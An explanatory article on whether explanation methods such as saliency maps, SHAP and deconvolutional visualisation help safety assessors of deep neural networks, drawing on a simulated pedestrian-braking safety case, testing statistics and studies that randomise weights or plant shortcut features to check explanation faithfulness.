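# Transparency and explainability of deep neural networks for safety assessment

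## What a safety assessment asks of a neural network

A deep neural network is a computer program built from many layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the resulting number. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs match the answers in the data well enough. Such networks now find pedestrians in camera images, read X-rays and run software agents. In each case, a safety assessor other than the designer has to judge whether the system is safe enough for its use. The assessor may be a regulator, a hospital's safety officer or an independent engineer.

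An assessor can read the code of ordinary software. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), an introduction from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a simplified aircraft autopilot as an example: if the nose drops, lift it; if the plane banks left, roll a little right. An assessor can find the rule that caused an odd manoeuvre, and can also work out before the flight what the autopilot will do if the nose drops at night or over the sea, because the rule doesn't depend on the time of day or the location. A linear model is nearly as easy to read. The paper's example predicts a salary from age and years of schooling, with one weight for each.

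A deep network may have millions or billions of weights. Each is tied to many others, and few correspond to anything a person has a word for. Rudner and Toner think "black box" is slightly the wrong name for this, because anyone with the file can look up every weight and the arithmetic is understood. But nobody can easily work out from the weights whether, for example, the network will miss a man in a dark coat. An inspector mostly has to find out by running the network on pictures of men in dark coats.

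### The terms

Transparency is how far a system's workings, data and limits are open to the people who must judge it. Explainability is how far someone can account for the system's outputs in terms that a given person can understand and use. Definitions of both words vary. In *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, Ward calls a model transparent only if people understand how it works, and explainable if they understand why it makes the decisions it does. By this definition, a large network stays opaque even after its owner publishes every weight. Rudner and Toner treat "explainability" as a synonym for "interpretability" and complain that the field uses its key terms loosely. So when a manufacturer's file describes a network as transparent, the assessor has to ask whether that means open weights or logic that a person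 can follow.

An explanation method produces an account of a trained network's behaviour. A local explanation covers one output. The best-known kind is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an input said to matter most for the output. A global explanation covers what the network has learned in general. Ward's example is a simpler model that approximates the whole network. The test for both kinds is faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation reflects what the network computes. An unfaithful explanation can mislead because it may still look plausible. For example, a saliency map that highlights a pedestrian's outline looks right to a viewer even if the network did not use the outline.

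Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof, for every input in a stated range. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case comes with supporting documents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists among these a plan that links each safety requirement to the test that supplies its evidence and gives the statistical confidence required. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would add a documented demonstration that the people deciding on release understand the system well enough. This would include showing that any simplifications in the argument are true enough for the decision.

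### Two questions about one pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, one network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones. The operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is meant to work, is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The detector must miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and raise at most one false alarm per thousand images within 80 m.

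On verification data not used in training, the first network alone missed pedestrians within 50 m in 165 of 92,592 images, or 0.18%. Its false alarms were about twice the limit. Adding the anomaly detector brought false alarms far below the limit and raised misses to 3.2%, still under the 7% allowed, so the system passes on these figures.

The verification data contain three human figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all at close range. Of these, 2,546 were of the construction worker and 13 were of the businesswoman. If the construction worker appears in about a third of the close images, as the even split of the data suggests, the combined system missed him in roughly 8% of the close images that show him. That rate is over the limit, although the average across all pedestrians is within it.

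A designer who sees this wants to know why these inputs failed and how to fix it. Perhaps the work clothes look like nothing in the training data. A local explanation suits this job well. The designer takes a rejected frame, marks the pixels that contributed most to the rejection, guesses the cause, adds training images or moves the threshold, and runs the tests again. The explanation can be partly wrong and still useful, because the new test results will show whether the guess was right.

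An assessor needs to know whether the failure rate is low enough over the whole operational design domain, and what evidence supports that claim. A good explanation of one rejected frame does little to answer this. The assessor also needs to know how often such frames occur in use and which other groups might have the same problem. Partly hidden pedestrians make up only about 0.5% of the verification images, but the first network missed 16% of them and the combined system missed 22%. Borg and colleagues record this weakness in their log of erroneous behaviour, but its effect on the overall failure rate depends on how common partly hidden pedestrians are, and a simulator script set that share.

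### What testing can support

If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent and representative of use, the chance of N tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. For small p, the solution is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after N tests without a failure, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

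Ten thousand clean tests therefore support a bound of three failures in ten thousand. A bound of one in ten million needs 30 million clean tests. A single failure raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N. If the designer retrains the network to fix that failure, the earlier tests were, strictly speaking, tests of a different program.

Independence and representativeness are the hardest requirements to meet. SMIRK's verification set has 208,884 images, and that many independent tests without a failure would support a bound of about 0.000014. But the images are video frames taken ten per second, and a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. The frames with people come from 1,848 scripted walks. That many tests without a failure would support a bound of only 0.0016, about a hundred times weaker. The walks also follow a grid of speeds,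 angles and distances, so they are not a random sample of what happens on a road. If each human figure counts as one test, N is three, which is too few for any useful bound.

The assessor also has to decide what counts as a failure. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian twice. The network made no error in one of those collisions, in which the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s.

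An explanation adds to such evidence only if it supports a claim about untested inputs. If the assessor had good grounds to believe that the detector responds to the shape of a head and legs and ignores clothing, tests on three figures would also provide some evidence about people in other clothes. Establishing those grounds requires a global explanation, or local explanations sampled as carefully as the tests, along with some measure of how often the explanation method is wrong. Ten thousand reassuring saliency maps are still only a sample, so the 3/N limit applies to them too.

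An explanation can reveal a problem more easily than it can show that a network is safe. A single faithful explanation might show that the detector relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use, such as the way the simulator draws shadows. That would undermine the claim that the tests were representative, however many of them the network had passed.

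### How far assessors use explanations

The car safety standard ISO 26262 requires traceability from requirements to design. The review *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale et al., 2020) notes that nobody has shown interpretability methods to be complete enough to provide this traceability. It also observes that designers mainly use these methods to improve network structure and training, and that the methods do little in practice to support a safety assessment.

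The observation is one sentence with no survey or count behind it. Most of its authors worked at the chip maker NVIDIA, so it carries some weight as informed opinion, but interviews about who uses explanations would be stronger evidence. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) repeats it almost word for word, but adds little support because it has the same lead author. SMIRK fits the pattern. None of the 34 pieces of documentation in its safety case is an explanation of a network output, and Borg and colleagues say that their models do not explain what they do.

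A possible reason is that the popular methods produce the wrong kind of output. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria from four publications on vehicle and machine-learning safety and examines whether the form of output from each of six kinds of explanation method could satisfy them. It argues that hazard identification needs a directed chain from a triggering condition to a dangerous behaviour. SHAP, a widely used method that scores how much each input feature contributed to an output, gives a ranked list, and better engineering will not change that. In one of the paper's driving examples, a change in image brightness coincided with a 32 m deviation in the planned path, but SHAP ranked the brightness change eighth among the possible factors.

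Only structural causal models, which map which variables affect which others, failed none of the 19 criteria. But when the team fitted such a model to its own driving data, the model picked up only three of seven kinds of image disturbance, while a plain comparison of clean and disturbed images found an effect for all seven. A method that fails none of the criteria can apparently still miss effects. The team scored the methods itself and tested only one driving system, and SHAP would have scored better under a looser reading of "causal" in the standards. The team accepts that a ranked list can still help identify possible causes to investigate.

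Researchers have also tried to give explanations a formal place in safety assessment. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes recording the results of explanation methods in the hazard log that England's health service requires, adding explanations of individual cases to the clinical safety case as supporting evidence, and monitoring explanations for drift once the product is in use. The proposed framework identifies where explanations could be included in an assessment, but leaves open whether an assessor's verdict would ever depend on one.

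Any such plan would also have to produce explanations in real time, which is difficult. SMIRK has to process at least ten images a second, and its decision to brake comes within four seconds of a collision. Mohseni and colleagues cite a method that needed 128 passes through a steering network to estimate the network's uncertainty. At SMIRK's median of 22 milliseconds per image, 128 consecutive passes would take 2.8 seconds. Explanation methods that rerun a network on many altered inputs face a similar delay. It is also unclear who would read the result, since a driver cannot study a saliency map in the time left. The run-time criteria that Priyadershi and colleagues derived require only a timely signal, the detection of anomalies and a continuously updated safety indicator. A run-time monitor, which watches a system in use and signals when not to trust its output, could meet these criteria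 without explaining anything.

The other difficulty is the lack of standard verification procedures. Mohseni and colleagues write that, because verification techniques for deep networks are lacking, developers often rely on accuracy over large test sets, which they consider insufficient for safety-critical use. In a later survey, they consider complete testing and verification infeasible for images and video. The York guidance that SMIRK follows accepts either testing or formal verification, and Borg and colleagues chose testing because it was much more mature for networks like theirs. Priyadershi and colleagues note that safety standards specify required outcomes but not methods. Two assessors following the same standard could therefore ask for quite different evidence about the same pedestrian detector.

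## Visualisation used to improve an image classifier

Mohseni and colleagues describe designers as the main users of explanation methods. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives an early and well-documented example of this. Zeiler and Fergus used visualisation to examine the best-known image classifier of the time, found faults in its first two layers, changed the design and got a lower error rate.

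Krizhevsky and colleagues had entered that classifier in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes such as "Pomeranian" and "car wheel". For 16.4% of the photographs, the right class was not among its top five guesses. The runner-up's error rate by the same measure was about 26%. Nobody could clearly explain why the network did so well. Zeiler and Fergus complained that without such an explanation, designers could only improve networks by trial and error.

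### From a unit's activity back to the image

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter is a grid of weights, and its response is high wherever the image patch beneath it matches the grid. The responses of one filter at all positions form a feature map. The network then sets negative responses to zero (rectification) and keeps only the highest response in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). The filters of the next layer slide over these maps instead of the image. Krizhevsky's network has five such layers, and three more turn the resulting features into class probabilities.

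Anyone can view a first-layer filter as a small picture, because its weights apply directly to pixels. The weights of a fourth-layer filter apply to the maps of the third layer, so a picture of them means little to the eye. Zeiler and Fergus got round this with a deconvolutional network, which runs the operations backwards from a single activation, meaning the response of one filter at one position in one image:

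1. Run the image through the network and record which position held the highest response in each pooling neighbourhood. These records are the "switches".
2. Choose an activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch recorded.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to estimate the activity in the layer below.
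6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the pixels are reached.

The resulting projection looks like a fragment of the original photograph, with the parts that contributed most to the activation standing out. Since the switches belong to one image, each projection is a local explanation. To get closer to a global explanation, Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest activations of each of a random selection of feature maps across a large set of images. Maps in the second layer responded to corners and edges, and maps in the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs. One fifth-layer map responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

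The procedure is close to computing the gradient of the activation, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter it. One difference is that in step 4, an exact gradient would let values through only where the forward pass had produced positive responses. In a footnote to the 2014 conference version of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus report that they tried this and got much less clear pictures. Choosing the clearer pictures carries little risk for a designer looking for ideas, but an assessor has more reason to worry because a clearer picture is not necessarily more faithful. Zeiler and Fergus also acknowledge in the conference version that each picture shows only one activation, not the joint activity of a layer.

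### Covering parts of the image

The occlusion test needs no access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability the network gave to the correct class at each position. A sharp drop in that probability indicates that the network needs the region covered by the square.

They also used the square to check the deconvolutional pictures. If a picture shows what a feature map responds to, covering that part of the image should reduce the map's activity, and it did. This was a small, early test of the pictures' faithfulness.

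The paper shows three photographs. In the first, covering a Pomeranian's face with a square made the correct class much less probable, and when a ball was still in view, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In the second, the strongest fifth-layer feature map responded to text on the side of a car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In the third, the strongest map responded to faces, but the classification depended on an Afghan hound. So in two of the three photographs, someone who saw only the strongest feature map would have misjudged what the classification depended on.

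### Changes to the first layer

Pictures of the first layer of Krizhevsky's network showed filters for very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a fine texture is sampled too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus traced the aliasing to the stride, the distance a filter moves between positions, which was four pixels. They reduced the stride to two, which gives roughly four times as many positions, and cut the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. In the new pictures the aliasing was gone and fewer filters were "dead". They had also noticed that a few filters came to dominate the first layer during training, so they scaled down any filter whose weights grew beyond a fixed size.

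On 50,000 validation images, a copy of Krizhevsky's network had an error rate of 18.1% and the redesigned network had 16.5%, which is about 800 fewer errors. The share of images on which the first guess was wrong fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. A combination of six networks had an error rate of 14.8% on the competition's test images, the best published result on that dataset at the time.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the pictures. The redesigned network also had full connections in its third to fifth layers, where Krizhevsky had left some out to split the work between two graphics processors. No experiment in the paper separates this change from the changes to the first layer. The middle layers clearly matter, since enlarging them later took another half a point off the error rate. The pictures suggested which way to change the filter size and stride, but not the exact values of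 seven and two. The error rate showed that the new design as a whole was better.

For a designer, this is enough to call the method a success, because it led to a better network and the improvement was measured on an independent benchmark. If the pictures had been misleading, the designer would have wasted a training run of about 12 days.

### What an assessor would still need

The improved classifier still misclassifies about 8,250 of the 50,000 images, and an assessor asked to approve it would start from these errors. The assessor could not use the visualisations to predict which images the classifier gets wrong, or to tell whether those images have something in common that matters for the intended use.

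The feature map that responds to grass might be harmless, or the network might be using grass as a shortcut for animals that people usually photograph in fields. The occlusion test could help to settle this if someone ran it on many suitable images. Zeiler and Fergus concluded from their occlusion experiments that the network does not rely only on the broad scene, but they show only three photographs. Even if those three were a random sample and all of them counted as passes, we could only say with 95% confidence that the network relies on the background in at most 63% of images (1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

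The assessor would also want to know how the network copes with images unlike its training data. Zeiler and Fergus tested this by keeping the learned features and retraining only the final classifying step on other image collections. On Caltech-256, with 60 training images per class, accuracy was 74.2%, against 55.2% for the best earlier method. On PASCAL 2012, where photographs show whole scenes and often several objects, the average was 79.0%, 3.2 points below the leading entry. The gap was about ten points for dining tables. Zeiler and Fergus suggest reasons for the weaker result, such as an output that allows only one label per image, but they found the weakness by testing, not by looking at the features.

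### Who uses explanations at work

One case can't show how common this use is. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations. The interviewers asked them how they developed models, what gave them trouble in deployment and whether explanations would help. The other thirty or so came from about twenty organisations, mostly members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. The interviewers asked them whether their organisation used explanations, what kind, for whom and at what stage, and how it decided when to use them.

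The most common users were the engineers and data scientists who trained the models. They used local explanations to debug a model or to check that it made sense before release. A table of eight selected deployments lists machine-learning engineers as the audience for five, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators for the other three. It lists no regulators. None of the interviewees reported deploying a global explanation, the kind an assessor would most need for a claim about untested inputs.

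Bhatt and colleagues write that most deployments served engineers, but they give no count. Their sample was not random, and many of the organisations used simpler models than deep networks. The study is good evidence that the pattern exists in a range of industries, but it only weakly supports any particular percentage.

It describes the obstacles in more detail. Organisations generally treated their own experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. When an explanation disagreed with the experts, the method might be at fault, or the explanation might correctly show that the model had learned a spurious correlation. Some organisations therefore had a person vet explanations before users saw them.

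Speed was another problem. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long. When the insurer ran it anyway, many of the drivers it returned were outliers. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, because explanations can reveal training data or help outsiders work out the model. Organisations also had no settled way to decide what an explanation was for.

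Engineers at a company that detects drivers' facial expressions on video could use saliency maps on very small datasets to work out why their network had detected a smile where there was none. They could not do this for 100 million frames. Averaging the maps did not help, because a given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next.

Banks come closest to an exception. Their internal risk and legal teams must review every model before use, under rules such as the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance. At institutions served by one company in the study, risk analysts use a credit model's importance scores to check, before launch, that it relies on the features a person would use. These analysts did not train the model, so they are assessors of a kind. But the models mostly work on tables, where each score belongs to a named quantity such as age, whereas a score for a single pixel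 has no such meaning.

A one-day workshop followed, with 33 participants from five countries: 15 machine-learning developers, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) open their report on the workshop, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, by stating that explainable machine learning, in its current form, does not serve transparency for people outside the developing organisation. They cite the interview study for this, so their statement does not independently confirm its finding, but the workshop discussions help to explain it. One participant said data scientists know about explanation methods but are "clueless about how to use" them. Another, from a financial institution, said they take an interest only when they have to.

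Later studies mostly agree. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Eighteen named debugging as a goal and only three named compliance with regulations, but 20 named increasing trust, which seems a wider purpose than Bhatt and colleagues found. However, eight respondents had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so any resulting trust may have had little basis. Twenty-six of the 34 still found the methods at least moderately helpful.

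Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, found similar doubts in 15 interviews with specialists in language software. Eleven were dissatisfied with current methods, and judging the quality of an explanation was among their main difficulties. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers and product owners at news organisations, cites the debugging finding as background. It also describes 22 interviews that Cools conducted at the BBC, where official policies call for explainability but teams interpret the term differently. None of this work focuses on safety assessors, so it offers little evidence of how well they would use the same tools.

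### Why the tools serve designers

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argued in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that different groups want different things from an explanation. Developers want help with testing and debugging. Users, and people concerned with fairness and accountability, want assurance that they can rely on the system. Explanation methods have served developers better than the other groups.

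The most obvious limitation is the access this method requires. The deconvolutional network needs the classifier's filters and the activity of every layer. Using its pictures to improve the classifier also requires the training data, which for ImageNet meant 1.3 million labelled photographs. A designer has all of this. An outsider could run the occlusion test using only the classifier's outputs, but would still need images typical of the intended use and could not fix any faults. People disagree about whether outside auditors should get the weights.

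Designers also find out quickly whether an explanation helped. An error rate of 18% measured on 50,000 images has a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a gain of 1.6 points is easy to detect. No such test set exists for measuring whether assessors' confidence is justified. A researcher could give explanations to only one of two groups of assessors, collect both groups' verdicts and wait to learn which systems were safe. That could take years, because serious failures are rare. By the usual statistical standards, showing that explanations raise the share of correct verdicts from 70% to 80% would also take roughly 300 verdicts in each group.

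Research on explanation methods suffers from the same lack of feedback. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that deep learning was able to advance ahead of its theory because researchers could use accuracy to tell which ideas worked, whereas explanation research has no measure as clear. They used a language model to review 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, because the model agreed with human readers on 88% of 25 sampled answers.

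*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) observes that researchers often don't specify who a method is for, and so produce methods that make most sense to people like themselves. A designer also usually starts with a suspicion about the network. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), which reports surveys of people using explanation systems, suggests that experienced users may mainly be confirming what they already suspect, though this is tentative because many of the participants were inexperienced. If it is right, an assessor who starts without a suspicion would get less from the same tool.

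Assessors do not necessarily need a separate set of tools. Suresh and colleagues warn against deriving people's needs from their job titles, and suggest that an auditor may want the same detail about single cases as an engineer. The bank analysts already use such detail. Where assessors and engineers need the same information, better access and training would help assessors more than new methods would. But access and training would not be enough for the parts of an assessment that need a causal chain or a failure rate, because importance scores provide neither.

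### Debugging as a way of removing hazards

Designers can fairly reply that finding and fixing a fault removes a hazard, whoever the tool was made for. The company that films drivers found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The company now limits such problems by training separate networks for signs such as closed eyes and yawning, then combining their outputs in a simple model to detect drowsiness. This design also helps assessors, because they can see which sign led to a warning.

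The reply establishes that debugging can make a system safer, but not how much risk remains. A fix can also introduce new faults, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did. Zeiler and Fergus's gain of 800 images is a net figure. Their redesign may have corrected 800 errors and introduced none, or corrected 2,800 and introduced 2,000, and the published error rates are consistent with both. Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee that it will be repaired. A workshop participant described language models that confused Paris Hilton with the hotel chain and the city, in an organisation that had no procedure for correcting such errors.

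Debugging could give an assessor more evidence if designers recorded which inputs they examined and how they chose them, the faults they found, the changes they made and the results of fresh tests afterwards. If the inputs were chosen at random, an assessor could use the number of faults per thousand inputs like any other test result. The engineers Bhatt and colleagues interviewed mostly used explanations as a sanity check, comparing them with their own intuition or an expert's, and such a check does not produce a failure rate.

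## Tests of whether saliency maps reveal faults

An engineer who checks a saliency map against intuition assumes that the map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, and found that the maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Later researchers planted faults in networks to see whether explanations would expose them, and others proved a limit on what some of the methods can guarantee.

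### Six attribution methods

Each method takes a network, an input x and one output score S(x), such as the score for "dog". It gives every feature of the input (in an image, usually every pixel) a number called an attribution.

- The plain gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, measures how fast the score changes as feature i changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw a saliency map for a given image and class.
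- Guided backpropagation comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It combines the rules of the exact gradient and of Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network: at each rectifier it passes a value back only if the unit's forward response and the value itself are both positive. This gave cleaner pictures than the deconvolutional network.
- *Grad-CAM* (2016) works with the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the score over each map to get a weight αₖ, then computes max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The result is a coarse map of regions.
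- Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the input with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), alters the input slightly many times, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them, typically a linear one. The weights of the simple model are the explanation.
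- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value from game theory, which treats features as players and the prediction as their payout. It adds the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. If the output is a × b, both features are 1 and the baseline is 0, the output changes only when the second feature arrives, so each gets ½.

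The gradient and Integrated Gradients can give very different attributions, even for a function of a single feature. Take f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the graph is flat, so the gradient is 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the slope between 0 and 2 and multiplies it by the distance. The slope is 1 over the first half of this interval and 0 over the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1.

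Both numbers are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to x. A small change would not affect the output, whereas setting x to 0 would reduce it to 0. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are "complete", meaning their attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline (for SHAP, the average output over baseline data). Here that difference is f(2) − f(0) = 1.

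The Integrated Gradients result therefore depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, it would also be 0. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If a network recognised a pedestrian by a black coat, the map would leave the coat blank.

### Random weights and random labels

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, a trained ImageNet classifier, by resetting its weights to random values in 17 stages, from the output to the input. At each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original. They also randomised single layers and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

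The second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses networks trained on shuffled labels until they reproduce more than 95% of those labels. Such a network has only memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If a saliency method gives much the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the method cannot be explaining the relation between images and labels.

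The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map however many layers were randomised, and it still highlighted most of the digit after the labels were shuffled. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions also stayed similar, but when plus and minus signs were included, the similarity vanished almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A viewer who sees only the size of each pixel's attribution could therefore accept a map from a randomised network.

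Whether Grad-CAM passes the test depends partly on how the similarity between maps is measured. Under structural similarity, which compares two images patch by patch, Grad-CAM's maps for the ImageNet classifier stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did.

An edge detector helps to explain these results. It marks sharp transitions in an image without using any network, and Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. In a network with one convolutional layer, they showed that the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and this pattern changes at edges. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the input. For a linear model with weights w, the gradient is w and Integrated Gradients gives (x − x′) × w. If w is random, the first map is white noise and the second is a noisy copy of the image. (The paper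 prints half this value for Integrated Gradients, which would break completeness, but the argument does not need the factor.)

Adebayo and colleagues also cite a mathematical analysis by Nie and others, which found that guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network seem to partly reconstruct the input. This makes Zeiler and Fergus's pictures weaker evidence of what their classifier had learned, although the redesign still lowered its error rate.

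Mohseni and colleagues cite the 2018 tests in support of their doubts about traceability under ISO 26262. The tests support only the narrower point that a map can't link a requirement to a design if it doesn't depend on the network's weights. Passing the tests doesn't mean that a map provides this link.

### How much of the test survives criticism

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images might explain the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond mainly to the digit, and the correct map for a trained network also highlights it, so the two maps can look alike whichever saliency method is used.

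Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. They trained a network on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random one, so it passed this test although it had failed in 2018. They judged example maps by eye, so their evidence shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but not how reliably it does so.

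Binder, Weber and colleagues pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that pure noise would do very well in the weight test, because one noisy map does not resemble another. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass. Randomising the layers near the output also leaves the earlier layers intact. If those earlier layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the randomisation.

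Binder and colleagues looked for such weaknesses because a different test, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, had ranked the methods differently. They blurred the 30 patches that each method scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test, the reverse of the 2018 order. Most of the team had helped develop another method that also did well. They acknowledge that blurring produces unnatural images and that other alterations would give different results.

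The randomisation test still sets a minimum requirement. If a method's map stays the same after the network is completely randomised, on images where the correct map should change, the method cannot help anyone find out what the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld keep this requirement but suspect it is too weak to distinguish between the methods in use. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a pass-or-fail check but reject it as a way of ranking methods. An assessor with white-box access could run the test on the network under assessment and discard any method that fails.

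### Faults that researchers planted

Explanations have sometimes exposed a network's reliance on an irrelevant feature. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. *Grad-CAM* reports that its maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. These results don't show how often an inspector using such explanations would miss a fault.

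Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately built faults into networks. They added a hospital's tag to every training X-ray of the hand of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a network meant to judge bone age could use the tag instead. For other networks, they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in place of the tag. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

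To confirm a fault, they took images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the tag and counted how many moved to the tagged class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% moved, and sound if fewer than 10% moved for any of the three shortcuts and any class. They then compared saliency maps by structural similarity. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The results for the tag on the hand X-rays were:

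| Method | Faulty network, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Faulty and sound networks, untagged image: similarity of their maps | Sound network, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
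| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The first column is encouraging because the faulty network's maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image. But the last column shows that a sound network's maps highlighted the tag nearly as strongly, even though that network ignored it, so an inspector could easily conclude that the sound network was faulty. No method reliably revealed the blurred-background fault, even to someone who knew what to look for.

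The middle column represents an inspector who does not suspect the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert this inspector. The guided backpropagation results support this conclusion, since the faulty and sound networks produced very similar maps. For the other three methods, the maps were only weakly similar on the team's own scale. This weak similarity would be useful to the inspector only if two sound networks produced more similar maps, and the table doesn't include that comparison. The inspector would also need a sound network to compare with.

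The team then showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Among participants who were not warned about shortcuts, those who saw no explanations gave both the sound and the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the sound one a 4 and the faulty one a 3. The maps made people more cautious about the faulty classifier, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. The only group to give a median as low as 2 had been warned about possible shortcuts and used a method that measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has defined in advance.

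An assessor is usually like the participants who received no warning. The designer has probably removed the shortcuts that anyone thought of, and the assessor has to find the rest. An assessor who already suspects a hospital tag can test this directly by pasting the tag onto other images and counting the changed answers, as the researchers did to confirm their faults. This test needs no explanation method and measures how often the tag changes the answer.

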